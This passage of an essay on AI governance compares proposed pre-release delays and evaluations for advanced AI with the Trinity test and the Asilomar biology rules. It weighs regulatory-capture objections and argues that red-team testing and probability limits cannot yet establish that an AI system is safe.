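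The 90-day wait is short compared with the time the biologists took, which was seven months from their letter to Asilomar and more than another year to get their rules. But some experts estimate that American companies lead Chinese ones by about 90 days, so a government afraid of China might refuse even that wait. A delay is only useful if evaluators know what to do with it. Ninety more days before Trinity would have been enough time for a second team to check the calculation, but probably not for an experiment to measure the nitrogen reaction.

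Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to suit itself. He has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei runs one of the companies that the rules would cover, and large companies can afford auditors and paperwork more easily than new competitors can. But the wait would mostly burden whichever company was ahead. Sacks's objection is close to Johnson's complaint about agencies that judge their own experiments. It is a good argument for keeping companies from writing the rules or choosing their evaluators, but it gives little support to letting them judge themselves.

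Mowshowitz instead finds it frustrating that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody will notice a bad safety argument, but they cannot produce a good one. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on physical laws that a red team could check. An AI red team can show that a system is dangerous by making it misbehave, but failing to make it misbehave is only weak evidence that it is safe.

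For the same reason, nobody could yet apply a limit like Compton's to AGI, because nobody can calculate the probability it would restrict. AI Impacts found few attempts to propose such a limit. A regulator who demanded proof that the risk was below three in a million would in effect be ordering a halt, since no developer could provide it, while one who accepted expert opinion would have to choose between estimates of 1% and 50%. Limiting something measurable, as the biologists did, avoids the problem only if the measurement is firmly connected to the danger. Weakened bacteria were safer whatever genes they carried, because a dead microbe cannot infect anyone. AI researchers have not found a test result that gives the same assurance about a system they do not understand.
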